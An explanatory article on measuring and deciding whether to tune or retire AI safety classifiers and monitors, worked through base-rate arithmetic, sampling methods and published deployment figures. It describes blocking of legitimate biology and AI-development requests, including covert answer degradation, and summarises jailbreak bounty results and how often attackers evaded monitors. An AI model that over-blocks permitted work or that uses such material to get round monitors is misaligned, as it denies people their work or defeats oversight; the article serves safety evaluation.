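# Retiring or tuning AI safety classifiers and monitors that raise many false alarms

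## What safety classifiers do and why most of their flags can be false

A safety classifier is a model that checks for one defined kind of harm, such as help with building a biological weapon. It scores a user's request, the AI system's reply, or an action the system is about to take, and raises a flag when the score exceeds a set threshold. The system may then refuse to answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or queue the conversation for a person to read later. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use classifiers on live traffic as a second line of defence because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's training to refuse.

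Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, and so is much of what the classifiers flag. Customers complain, reviewers close one false alert after another, and eventually somebody proposes loosening the classifier or switching it off. Sometimes that is the right decision. But even a very good classifier can raise mostly false flags, because when harmful traffic is rare, wrongly flagging a small fraction of the harmless traffic can produce more false flags than true ones.

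### Four kinds of system, and who pays for their mistakes

Some classifiers block responses, so when they err, a user gets no answer to a legitimate question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an early set built for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These classifiers were trained on synthetic examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to stop. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores every exchange while the model is still writing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier,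 and the system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

A fallback softens that by giving the user an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that caught almost every biology query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice on the grounds that it let the company release the model for everything else weeks or months earlier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation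 stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may then fall back again because the text that triggered the classifier is still there. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger one with text they never typed. In some categories, Anthropic charges for a request even if it is blocked before any output.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement, in which monitors route suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that a flag instead delays the response until a further automated check ends. If many of an account's recent requests looked risky, OpenAI may run this check on every request from that account for a while, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. A cluster of false positives can therefore slow all of a person's work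 with the model. OpenAI adds that a notice about this check does not by itself mean that the user broke any rule.

From here on, "monitor" means a classifier that sends its flags to a log or a reviewer and doesn't block anything. Anthropic runs offline classifiers, which are more powerful than its real-time ones, to look for jailbreaks after they happen. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another monitor, which summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. A monitor's false flags take up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 10,000 flags take more than 800 hours to read. A false flag affects the user only if the reviewer also makes a mistake, since the company can then warn the account holder or close the account.

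The last kind checks the actions of an agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the developer by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that developers accepted 93% of those prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit inside the project without a check, and a classifier approves or blocks all other actions in the developer's place. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

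False blocks here affect the supervising developer, mostly by causing delay. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. Agents take many steps, and if the errors were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic says it lets the agent continue after a denial because ending the session at every false positive would make long tasks impractical, whereas a retry adds little delay.

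### Counting the errors

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. Each conversation then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether it was flagged.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
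| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,999 harmless conversations that were flagged are false positives, and the 10 harmful conversations that were not flagged are false negatives. The usual measures are all ratios between numbers in this table, and they differ in their denominators. The last column below gives the same measures for a better classifier that still catches 90 harmful conversations but wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless ones, or about 500.

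| Measure | Calculation | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful ÷ all conversations | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Detection rate (recall) | flagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 1% | 0.05% |
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ all conversations | 1.01% | 0.06% |
| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flags | 0.9% | 15% |

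Operators of a real service have to estimate the cells of the first table from samples, because they don't know which of the unflagged conversations were harmful. Published figures usually give one or two of the measures, and different companies and teams choose different ones. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, which includes both correct and mistaken refusals. With harm this rare, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, but precision is unknown. The 0.4% for auto mode is a false-positive rate measured over single actions, so it can't be usefully compared with the 0.05%. Anthropic also published a false-negative rate for auto mode of 17% on real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, which corresponds to a detection rate of 83%, though it is based on 52 cases.

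### Why rare harms produce false flags

The classifier in the example is a good detector. It is 90 times as likely to flag a given harmful conversation as a given harmless one. But the harmless conversations outnumber the harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, and so about 111 false flags arrive for every true one. As a formula:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

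When harm is rare, false positives make up most of the denominator in the precision formula. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a twentieth instead would raise precision to 15%, but 85% of flags would still be false. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

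Stefan Axelsson makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He begins *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate and false-positive rate are the same as in the example above, so the answer is nearly the same.

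Axelsson then supposed a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that missed nothing would be right in 66% of its alarms, and one with a detection rate of 70% would be right in 58%. At one in 1,000, even the perfect detector would be right in about 2%, and Axelsson believed, though he had not measured it, that the security officer would by then no longer care when the alarm went off. *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000), the journal version, repeats his conclusion that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. He said that the probabilities were assumptions, but the same calculation works with other values.

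A classifier's precision depends on its traffic as well as on the classifier itself. If the classifier in the example were used, unchanged, on a group of users among whom one conversation in 100 is harmful, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 48%. A fall in precision from one month to the next may therefore mean only that there were fewer attackers. A high share of harmless conversations among the unflagged ones is also weak evidence that a classifier works. In the example, 99.999% of unflagged conversations are harmless, but so are 99.99% of all conversations.

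### Two true descriptions of one system

The same 9,999 false flags give two correct but very different error rates. They are 99% of the classifier's 10,089 flags, which a critic might cite, and 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which the classifier's owner might cite. A reviewer who reads flags all day therefore sees almost nothing but false alarms, even though an ordinary user's harmless conversations are rarely flagged.

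Neither is enough to decide whether to keep the system. The two-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe includes a probe that looks hopeless by the critic's measure. The probe escalates roughly 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refuses 0.05%, so about 99 of every 100 escalations end without a refusal. That is no reason to remove the probe, because an escalation uses only a little computing and the user never learns of it. Auto mode has a similar first stage, which wrongly flags 8.5% of benign actions before a slower second check reduces this to 0.4%. The same error rates would be intolerable if either first stage blocked users outright.

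The low false-positive rate doesn't show whether the classifier is worth keeping either. One per cent of a million conversations means ten thousand people get a refused or degraded answer, and whether that is justified depends on what the 90 caught conversations would have led to. It probably isn't justified if they were attempts at spam. If a few were serious attempts to make a pathogen, the false alarms are easier to justify, but we can tell how much easier only by comparing the harm they cause with the harm the classifier prevents.

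Whether a flag counts as false also depends on what the company meant to flag, which can include content it believes to be harmless. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on requests that are likely benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In hacking-related work, Anthropic aims to block uses it classes as prohibited, such as ransomware, and as high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (common in authorised security testing as well as in attacks). It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, to reduce the number of dangerous requests that slip past. Some benign requests, such as those for help with debugging, are blocked as a result.

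When a penetration tester with a signed contract asks Fable 5 for an exploit, the request is correctly flagged by the classifier's definition, although no harm is expected. If only requests from people who mean harm count as harmful, that flag is false, and the classifier's precision is lower even though its verdicts are the same. Anyone who quotes a share of false flags should say which definition of the target they used. Here a false positive is a flag on something outside the harm the classifier is meant to catch. Flags in the safety margin are therefore false positives, though intended ones.

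### What an operator can change

Low precision also leaves open how to respond to a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later answer to Axelsson's problem, notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set in advance how long to wait before responding. The response is one of several things an operator can change while keeping the classifier in place. The options below are ordered from mildest to most severe.

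1. Change the threshold. A higher one produces fewer flags of both sorts, true and false. Axelsson noted that the two rates are tied together: a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%. The threshold need not be the same for everyone. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions more sensitive filters for users who repeatedly break the rules, which the company lifts after a period of better behaviour.

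2. Redefine the target. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier to carve out benign uses such as interpreting lab results, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. That is a fall in flags. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

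3. Change the consequence. The classifier fires as before and something milder, or at least more honest, follows. Fable 5 at first had invisible safeguards against requests for help with developing frontier language models, and its answers got worse without notice. After protests Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 and, in a statement that Willison reproduces, called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

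4. Restrict the scope, so that the classifier covers fewer people or less of what they do. OpenAI lets security professionals who verify their identity keep the stronger model for work that its monitors would otherwise reroute, and it planned to move in most cases from checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests.

5. Replace the classifier with a better one. Cunningham and colleagues put the refusal rate on production traffic at 0.073% for their version of the older system and 0.050% for the new one. Over the same change, the rate at which hired attackers found serious holes fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts. A new model can thus improve both kinds of error at once, which a new threshold on the old model cannot do.

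6. Retire it, with or without a successor. In the example, retirement without a successor spares 9,999 harmless conversations a flag and raises the number of harmful ones that pass unnoticed from 10 to 100, unless some other safeguard catches them.

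## Measuring a classifier's errors on live traffic

In the running example, the classifier misses 10 harmful conversations, and retiring it would let through 100. The operator of a real service wouldn't know either number, because none of the 10,089 flags or 989,911 unflagged conversations would be labelled. They would have to estimate the errors by reading samples. This works best in the following order: write down what counts as a correct flag, label a random sample of flags, search the unflagged traffic for misses, pay people to try to get past the classifier, and then break the results down by user group, language and topic.

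### Writing down what counts

People who label traffic without a written definition of a violation will decide case by case, and their early labels will follow a different rule from their late ones. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, particularly for code, since coding is one of the most common legitimate uses of AI. They also score the user's request separately from the model's reply. Live traffic should be labeled the same way. When a user asks for ransomware and the model declines, a classifier that reads requests should fire but one that reads replies should not, so a single "harmful" label can't be used to grade both.

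The definition must also specify how much text the label covers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes monitors that take one message or the whole conversation so far as input, and monitors that assess the intention behind a list of tasks or the assistant's latest action. The choice matters most for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring service for business customers, looks for patterns across requests because each step of such an attack can appear harmless alone, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). A reviewer who reads those requests one at a time will mark a correct flag as false.

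If the company deliberately blocks some content that is probably harmless, as a safety margin, reviewers need a third label for it. Otherwise these intended false positives are counted together with the classifier's mistakes, and only the mistakes help engineers decide what to fix.

### Labelling a sample of the flags

The sample has to be random, because flags that users complained about are mostly false and flags that a reviewer escalated are mostly true. Suppose the operator reads 400 of the 10,089 flags, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each, and finds four harmful conversations. The estimated precision is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, so the full set of flags might contain from 27 to 258 harmful conversations.

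The same 400 labels give a precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If 396 of them are false, the whole set contains about 9,990 false flags, give or take a hundred or so. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so dividing by a million gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%, with very little sampling error. A week of reading is therefore enough to measure how often the classifier flags harmless traffic. It can't measure the detection rate, because none of the 400 conversations is a miss.

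A single customer can dominate a random sample of flags. In August 2026, one Anthropic monitor flagged more than 100,000 cases of child-abuse material from one customer, according to the Hindi-language news site ABP Live. A random sample of that month's flags might consist largely of that customer's conduct and make the monitor's precision look very high. Precision can look low when one company's harmless software triggers a classifier thousands of times a day. Sampling accounts first and then a few flags from each gives a second estimate, and the operator should report both.

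Labellers also disagree, and when harm is rare, a high overall agreement rate can hide how much. If two people read the same 400 flags and each marks four as harmful, but only two of those are the same, they agree on 396 of 400, or 99%. Yet they agree on only two of the six flags that either marked as harmful. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.5 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Precision is 0.5% if both labellers must mark a flag as harmful for it to count, and 1.5% if one is enough. A third reader with expertise in the subject can settle the six, but the result should also include the range.

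Many companies use a language model to do the labelling, but the model makes errors of its own. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's advice to check such graders against human experts and to report the statistical uncertainty. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) describes a 2025 public contest to break the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, in which the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Even a few refusals matter, because a grader is most likely to refuse the most dangerous text, and dropping those cases would remove true positives from a sample that contains only a handful.

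Sometimes a company can't read the conversations its classifier flags. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, conversations stay in the customer's own storage and Anthropic's staff can't review them. An automated system writes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. Anthropic can count its flags, but it learns their precision only if customers report what they found.

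### Searching the unflagged traffic

An operator can look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose the operator reads 3,000 of them, which takes 250 hours, and finds no harm. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this result, known as the rule of three, after *n* harmless conversations we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Here that limit is one in 1,000, so there could be as many as about 990 misses in 989,911 conversations, when the true number is 10.

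If the classifier missed 990 harmful conversations, its 90 catches would be a detection rate of 8% instead of 90%. The sample is too small to distinguish a good classifier from one that never flags anything. If the classifier had flagged none of the 100 harmful conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 74% of the time. To lower the upper limit to 10 misses, the operator would have to read about 297,000 conversations and find no harmful ones.

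Readers therefore have to concentrate on conversations where misses are more likely, and the classifier's score is the easiest way to find them. Suppose 10,000 unflagged conversations scored just under the threshold, and 8 of the 10 misses are among them. The operator uses 2,500 of the 3,000 readings on this group. Each conversation in the group has a one-in-four chance of being selected, so each miss found counts as four. On average the readers find two misses, which gives an estimate of eight, and they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Spreading all 3,000 readings evenly over the traffic gave a 3% chance of finding any.

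The other 500 readings go to the remaining 979,911 conversations, and every part of that score range needs some chance of selection for the estimated total to be reliable. If those readings turn up no misses, there could still be up to about 5,900, a higher limit than before. Sampling by score helps estimate the misses that the classifier nearly caught, but it provides little information about those it confidently scored as harmless, which tend to include the successful evasions.

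A second detector of a different kind can search that region. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations, including 72 of the 90 that the first classifier caught. If the two detectors' errors are independent, multiplying 90 by 80 and dividing by 72 gives the total of 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way from two rounds of trapping. But two detectors usually miss the same hard cases. If both had caught 78 of the same conversations instead of 72, the formula would give a total of about 92, and the first classifier would appear to have missed 2 conversations instead of 10. The method therefore works best with detectors that differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers correlated with each other.

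Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, after finding that contractors had used its models without the biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human turn from the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a system by attacking it. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

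This is much better than reading chats at random, since finding nothing harmful in 3,000 of the 133 million would have left room for 133,000 harmful ones. But the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate on this traffic. If Anthropic knows how many of the red-teaming exercises asked for dangerous biology, it can estimate that rate by checking what share of those the model marked. That estimate would be for red-teamers' prompts, and an infiltrator might write differently.

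### What blocking hides

Labellers can read the whole conversation when a monitor flags it, but when a classifier blocks it, they see only the request or a partial reply. They don't know what the model would have answered, how the user would have followed up, or why the user was asking. Many requests in biology and hacking are ambiguous until the third or fourth exchange, so blocked cases are also the hardest to label.

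Blocking can also hide what other classifiers would have done. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) describes this problem in web firewalls, which screen requests to a website. When one rule blocks a request, evaluation stops, and the security team never learns whether other rules would have fired. To see every rule that matched, customers had to log requests instead of blocking them. Cloudflare addressed this by running every detection on every request and leaving the decision to block to a separate step. An AI company deciding whether to retire one of several classifiers could log their results in the same way to see which flags only that classifier raises.

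Shadow running solves most of this for a classifier that isn't yet in force. The conversation continues as if the classifier didn't exist, so labellers can read to the end. This needn't add any delay, because a detection that blocks nothing can run after the request has gone through, as Cloudflare points out. But harmful conversations also continue, so for severe harms an older safeguard has to stay on. The new classifier then receives only the exchanges that the older safeguard lets finish, and its flag count may be too low.

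Shadow running also can't show how people react to refusals. Someone whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it and trigger the classifier three more times, while an attacker may learn from each refusal. For low-severity harms, an operator can instead let through a small random share of flagged requests and observe what follows. For severe harms, it can generate the blocked answer and show it only to a labeller, which shows what the model would have said but not why the user asked. Fallbacks lose less information than refusals because the conversation continues with the weaker model.

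### Testing against people who want to get through

Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attackers, so even a perfect sample of it would be of little use for measuring evasion. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a single approach that would get the guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. An approach that produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

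The resulting rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is much lower than the older system's 0.0187, where testers found 13 in 695,000. But the new rate is based on only one event. If attempts were independent, its 95% interval would extend to 0.028 per thousand, which is above the old system's rate. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a gap this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The testers also worked with partly different questions and rewards. The improvement is probably real, but the ratio of nearly four is imprecise.

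The researchers limited the denominator of the vulnerability rate to queries from users whom the classifier had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for other work. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, which enlarges the denominator and by itself lowers the measured vulnerability rate.

The results also depend on who does the testing and how long it lasts. For an intermediate version of the system, no bounty participant found an approach that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did. In the seven-day contest in 2025, the earlier classifiers held for five days, and then four people got through every level. A five-day contest would have missed these failures. The attackers did have one advantage, which was immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough.

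Operators can also test detection with testers who don't know the classifier is there. Anthropic was running a nuclear-weapons classifier on part of its traffic when some of its red-teamers, unaware of it, ran routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic says the classifier flagged the prompts. Tests like this check the whole path from the model to the reviewer's screen, so they can reveal software faults that testing the classifier alone would miss. Operators should report the results separately from the estimates for ordinary traffic. The results also go out of date. In 2025, Anthropic expected the effectiveness of its safeguards to change as attackers and defenders adapted.

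### Whose conversations the classifier gets wrong

A classifier with a low overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag a large share of one group's conversations. Suppose biologists write 2% of the conversations in the running example, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else's. For the overall rate to be 1%, it must flag about a quarter of the biologists' harmless conversations.

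The concentration can be even greater. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covert limits on help with AI development, it estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The limits would have affected 30% or more of those organisations' requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, or 3% or more if they sent ten times the average. Either figure is more informative than 0.03% for a research group deciding whether to use the model.

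Topic matters for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although they had set all of them to the same overall rate. Topics also change with the news. Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, an error that a sample from a month with little such news would have missed. The mistakes became clear when another tool summarised several flagged conversations together.

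Each language needs its own sample, as do long conversations and uploaded files. The rule of three applies to each sample. If a labeller reads 200 harmless conversations in Swahili and the classifier flagged none of them, the false-positive rate for Swahili could still be 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the average in the example. Splitting the same data fifty ways will also make some groups look bad by chance, so the operator should choose the groups in advance and draw a fresh sample for any that looks bad.

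### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Researchers have built test sets of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest is a hand-written set with questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench is a much larger set generated by language models. A model or classifier that refuses many of these prompts is reacting to words rather than meaning, and an engineer can see which words. The refusal rate on these sets is a poor predictor of how a system will treat its users, though developers often use it as one.

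Results on these test sets can mislead because live traffic has a different mix of prompts. Suppose prompts of this sort make up 0.5% of live traffic. Classifier A flags 20% of them and 0.01% of everything else, which comes to 0.11% of live traffic. Classifier B flags only 5% of them but 0.3% of everything else, which comes to 0.32%. B therefore flags a quarter as many test prompts as A but about three times as much live traffic. Test prompts are also short and self-contained, whereas live classifiers read long conversations, files and search results. Developers can also train on the test sets, since they are public.

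Benchmarks that weren't designed to test refusals don't reliably predict a classifier's errors on live traffic either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model at rates that varied widely between test sets, reaching 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Results from a single prompt are even less reliable. Understanding AI reported that "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filter but got a normal answer within days.

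Real conversations from another service give a closer estimate of the refusal rate on live traffic, but the estimate can still be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. An operator relying on WildChat would therefore have expected equal rates on live traffic, but on Anthropic's own traffic one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different models, which may account for part of the gap.

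Prompt sets are better for showing what a detector responds to, if they put harmful and harmless content in the same wording. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, an independent benchmark of commercially available supervision systems, found that the systems often let through a plain question about making a bomb but flagged every question inside a known jailbreak template, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. A test made up only of harmful prompts in those templates would have given the systems a perfect score. In the benchmark itself, every system detected 80% or less of the harmful prompts in at least one category.

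### 0.05% against 0.38%

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% of queries that their new system flagged in shadow running with 0.38% for its predecessor, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much the classifiers changed the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's 2025 post says that the change wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% counts only the classifiers' own refusals, on traffic to a later model. The paper's appendix instead dates its production rates to the first week after deployment. A sample of 5,000 would also be too small to measure the new rate, because at 0.05% it would contain only two or three flags.

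The fairer comparison for the 0.05% is the 0.073% that the paper gives for its own version of the older system, which makes the fall about a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with 0.38%. It also describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", although the paper reports no labelling of the flagged queries.

### A perfect score on synthetic prompts

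Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't share classified material and Anthropic wouldn't share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated this. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

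Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) rounded to 96%. There were no false positives, so every error was a miss, and the accuracy and detection rate together imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are far rarer in live traffic. In the running example, a classifier that never fired would be 99.99% accurate, because only 0.01% of the traffic is harmful.

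The result of zero false positives is also weaker evidence than it seems. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and by the rule of three the false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 37,000 false flags. The benign prompts were also clear examples written to be benign, while Anthropic says that real traffic proved "more complex and surprising". It says the classifier still performed well there but doesn't give a rate.

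### Another classifier as the standard of truth

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review, and whether Claude refused. The assessments go to offline review and don't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, so labellers can see how a flagged conversation ended.

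On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of those marked high-priority, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The stronger classifier is a language model prompted to judge conversations, which lets researchers compare verdicts on far more conversations than people could read. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives some reason to trust such a judge. It found that a leading general-purpose model, simply asked to monitor inputs, did significantly better than the specialised products. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, and the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be well above or below that.

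Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment also flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. In the worst case, those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations and only 580 harmful ones, and self-assessment catches none of the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true detection rate is then 58%. In the best case, all 780 are harmful and self-assessment also catches the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true detection rate is 98%. If the two models tend to miss the same harmful conversations, the true rate will be towards the lower end of this range.

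The same difficulty affects the false positives. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. If the stronger classifier was one of those methods, a comparison that treated its verdicts as correct would have counted these discoveries as false positives. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the conversations on which the two systems disagree, and smaller samples of those on which they agree, since both can misjudge the same conversation.

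A 1% false-positive rate makes a smaller share of flags wrong here than in the running example, because self-assessment looks for anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy, which is far more common than attempts to build a weapon. If one conversation in 100 met that description and the 78% figure were the true detection rate, about 44% of flags would be correct. In Anthropic's internal hacking tests, where self-assessment was the only safeguard, attackers deliberately trying to evade it succeeded in 54% of cases, ABP Live reports.

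## What a high dismissal rate does and does not show

Suppose a reviewer must escalate or dismiss each of the 10,089 flags in the running example. A reviewer who made no mistakes would escalate the 90 harmful conversations and dismiss the other 9,999 flags, a dismissal rate of 99.1%. A reviewer who missed 30 of the 90 would dismiss 99.4%. A reviewer who closed every flag unread would dismiss 100% and miss all 90 harmful conversations. The three rates differ by less than one percentage point.

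When harm is rare, even perfect reviewers dismiss almost every flag, so a high dismissal rate doesn't show whether the classifier is noisy, the reviewers are careless, or both. To find out, an operator needs to know why reviewers dismissed the flags and whether they were right to. Some software teams remove a check once developers reject too many of its warnings, which makes sense only if most of the rejections are right.

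### Why people dismiss flags

| Reason for dismissal | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The flag was wrong | A biology classifier fires on a recipe for yoghurt | Retrain or redefine the classifier |
| The flag was correct, but the context made the activity harmless | A tester under contract asks for an exploit | Supply the missing context, or exempt the user |
| The flag was a duplicate | One conversation triggers the same classifier ten times | Group the flags into one case |
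| The flag was correct, but the reviewer could do nothing about it | The company has already closed the account | Log it without asking for a decision |
| The flag was correct, and the reviewer was wrong to dismiss it | A reviewer closes a real attack after reading one line | Fix the workload, training or screen layout |

A dismissed flag shows that the classifier misjudged content only if the flag was wrong. If a reviewer dismissed a correct flag, the fault is in the review, and an operator who loosened the classifier in response would make the problem worse.

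Security teams often call all of these "false positives". In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for break-ins, and interviewed 21 people at seven such centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of alarms are false. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was an actual threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

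When the interviewers asked what a false positive was, an incident responder described "benign triggers", in which a rule matches exactly what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate business purpose. Another interviewee described a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. Its alerts are correct, but it fires constantly because many companies still run those versions and have chosen to accept the risk. A different rule, meant to catch database attacks, mistakenly fired every time one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

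Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. The evidence for "most" is thin because it comes from interviewees' memories rather than a labelled sample of alarms, and managers helped choose the participants. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later collected 115 million alerts from one centre because earlier work had relied on user studies. The distinction between false positives and benign triggers matters even if the proportion is uncertain, since better detection wouldn't reduce the Java alarms. Sometimes the remedy isn't technical. One team investigated a flood of strange traffic that came from a new security tool, which colleagues had installed without telling them.

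Incentives affect the dismissal rate too. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told the interviewers that they forward doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which encourages analysts to dismiss alarms quickly. Two teams could therefore dismiss very different shares of the same alarms.

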